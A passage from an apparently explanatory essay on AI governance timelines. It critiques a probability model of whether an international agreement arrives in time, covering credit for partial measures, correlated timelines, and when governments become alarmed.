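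In the other direction, the calculation gives no credit for anything short of a signed agreement. A failed attempt might still produce devices for checking data centres, or a working channel for reporting accidents. Suppose these reduce the risk by one point when no agreement arrives in time. With three years left, governance work is then worth

(0.10 × 10) + (0.90 × 1) = 1.9 points,

almost as much as the laboratory work. A small benefit from partial measures can matter as much as the agreement itself when the agreement will probably be late.

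The calculation also treats the arrival of AI and the speed of negotiation as unrelated, though rapid progress would probably frighten governments into negotiating faster. If the logarithms of the time until AI arrives and the time needed to negotiate had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of an agreement in time would fall from 38% to about 34%. It falls because the same correlation makes governments negotiate more slowly when AI is far away, and most of the timely agreements came from those cases.

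A larger problem is that the estimate counts from a risk awareness moment, and it is doubtful whether the incidents of 2026 amounted to one. If that moment is still a year away, someone who thinks three years remain should use the two-year figure, which lowers the chance of an agreement in time from 25% to 5%. If governments become frightened enough only when AI is one year from the point of no return, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000. The curve is least reliable that far from the median, and frightened governments might act faster than it predicts, but they would have to reach an agreement in half the shortest time in Guest's range.
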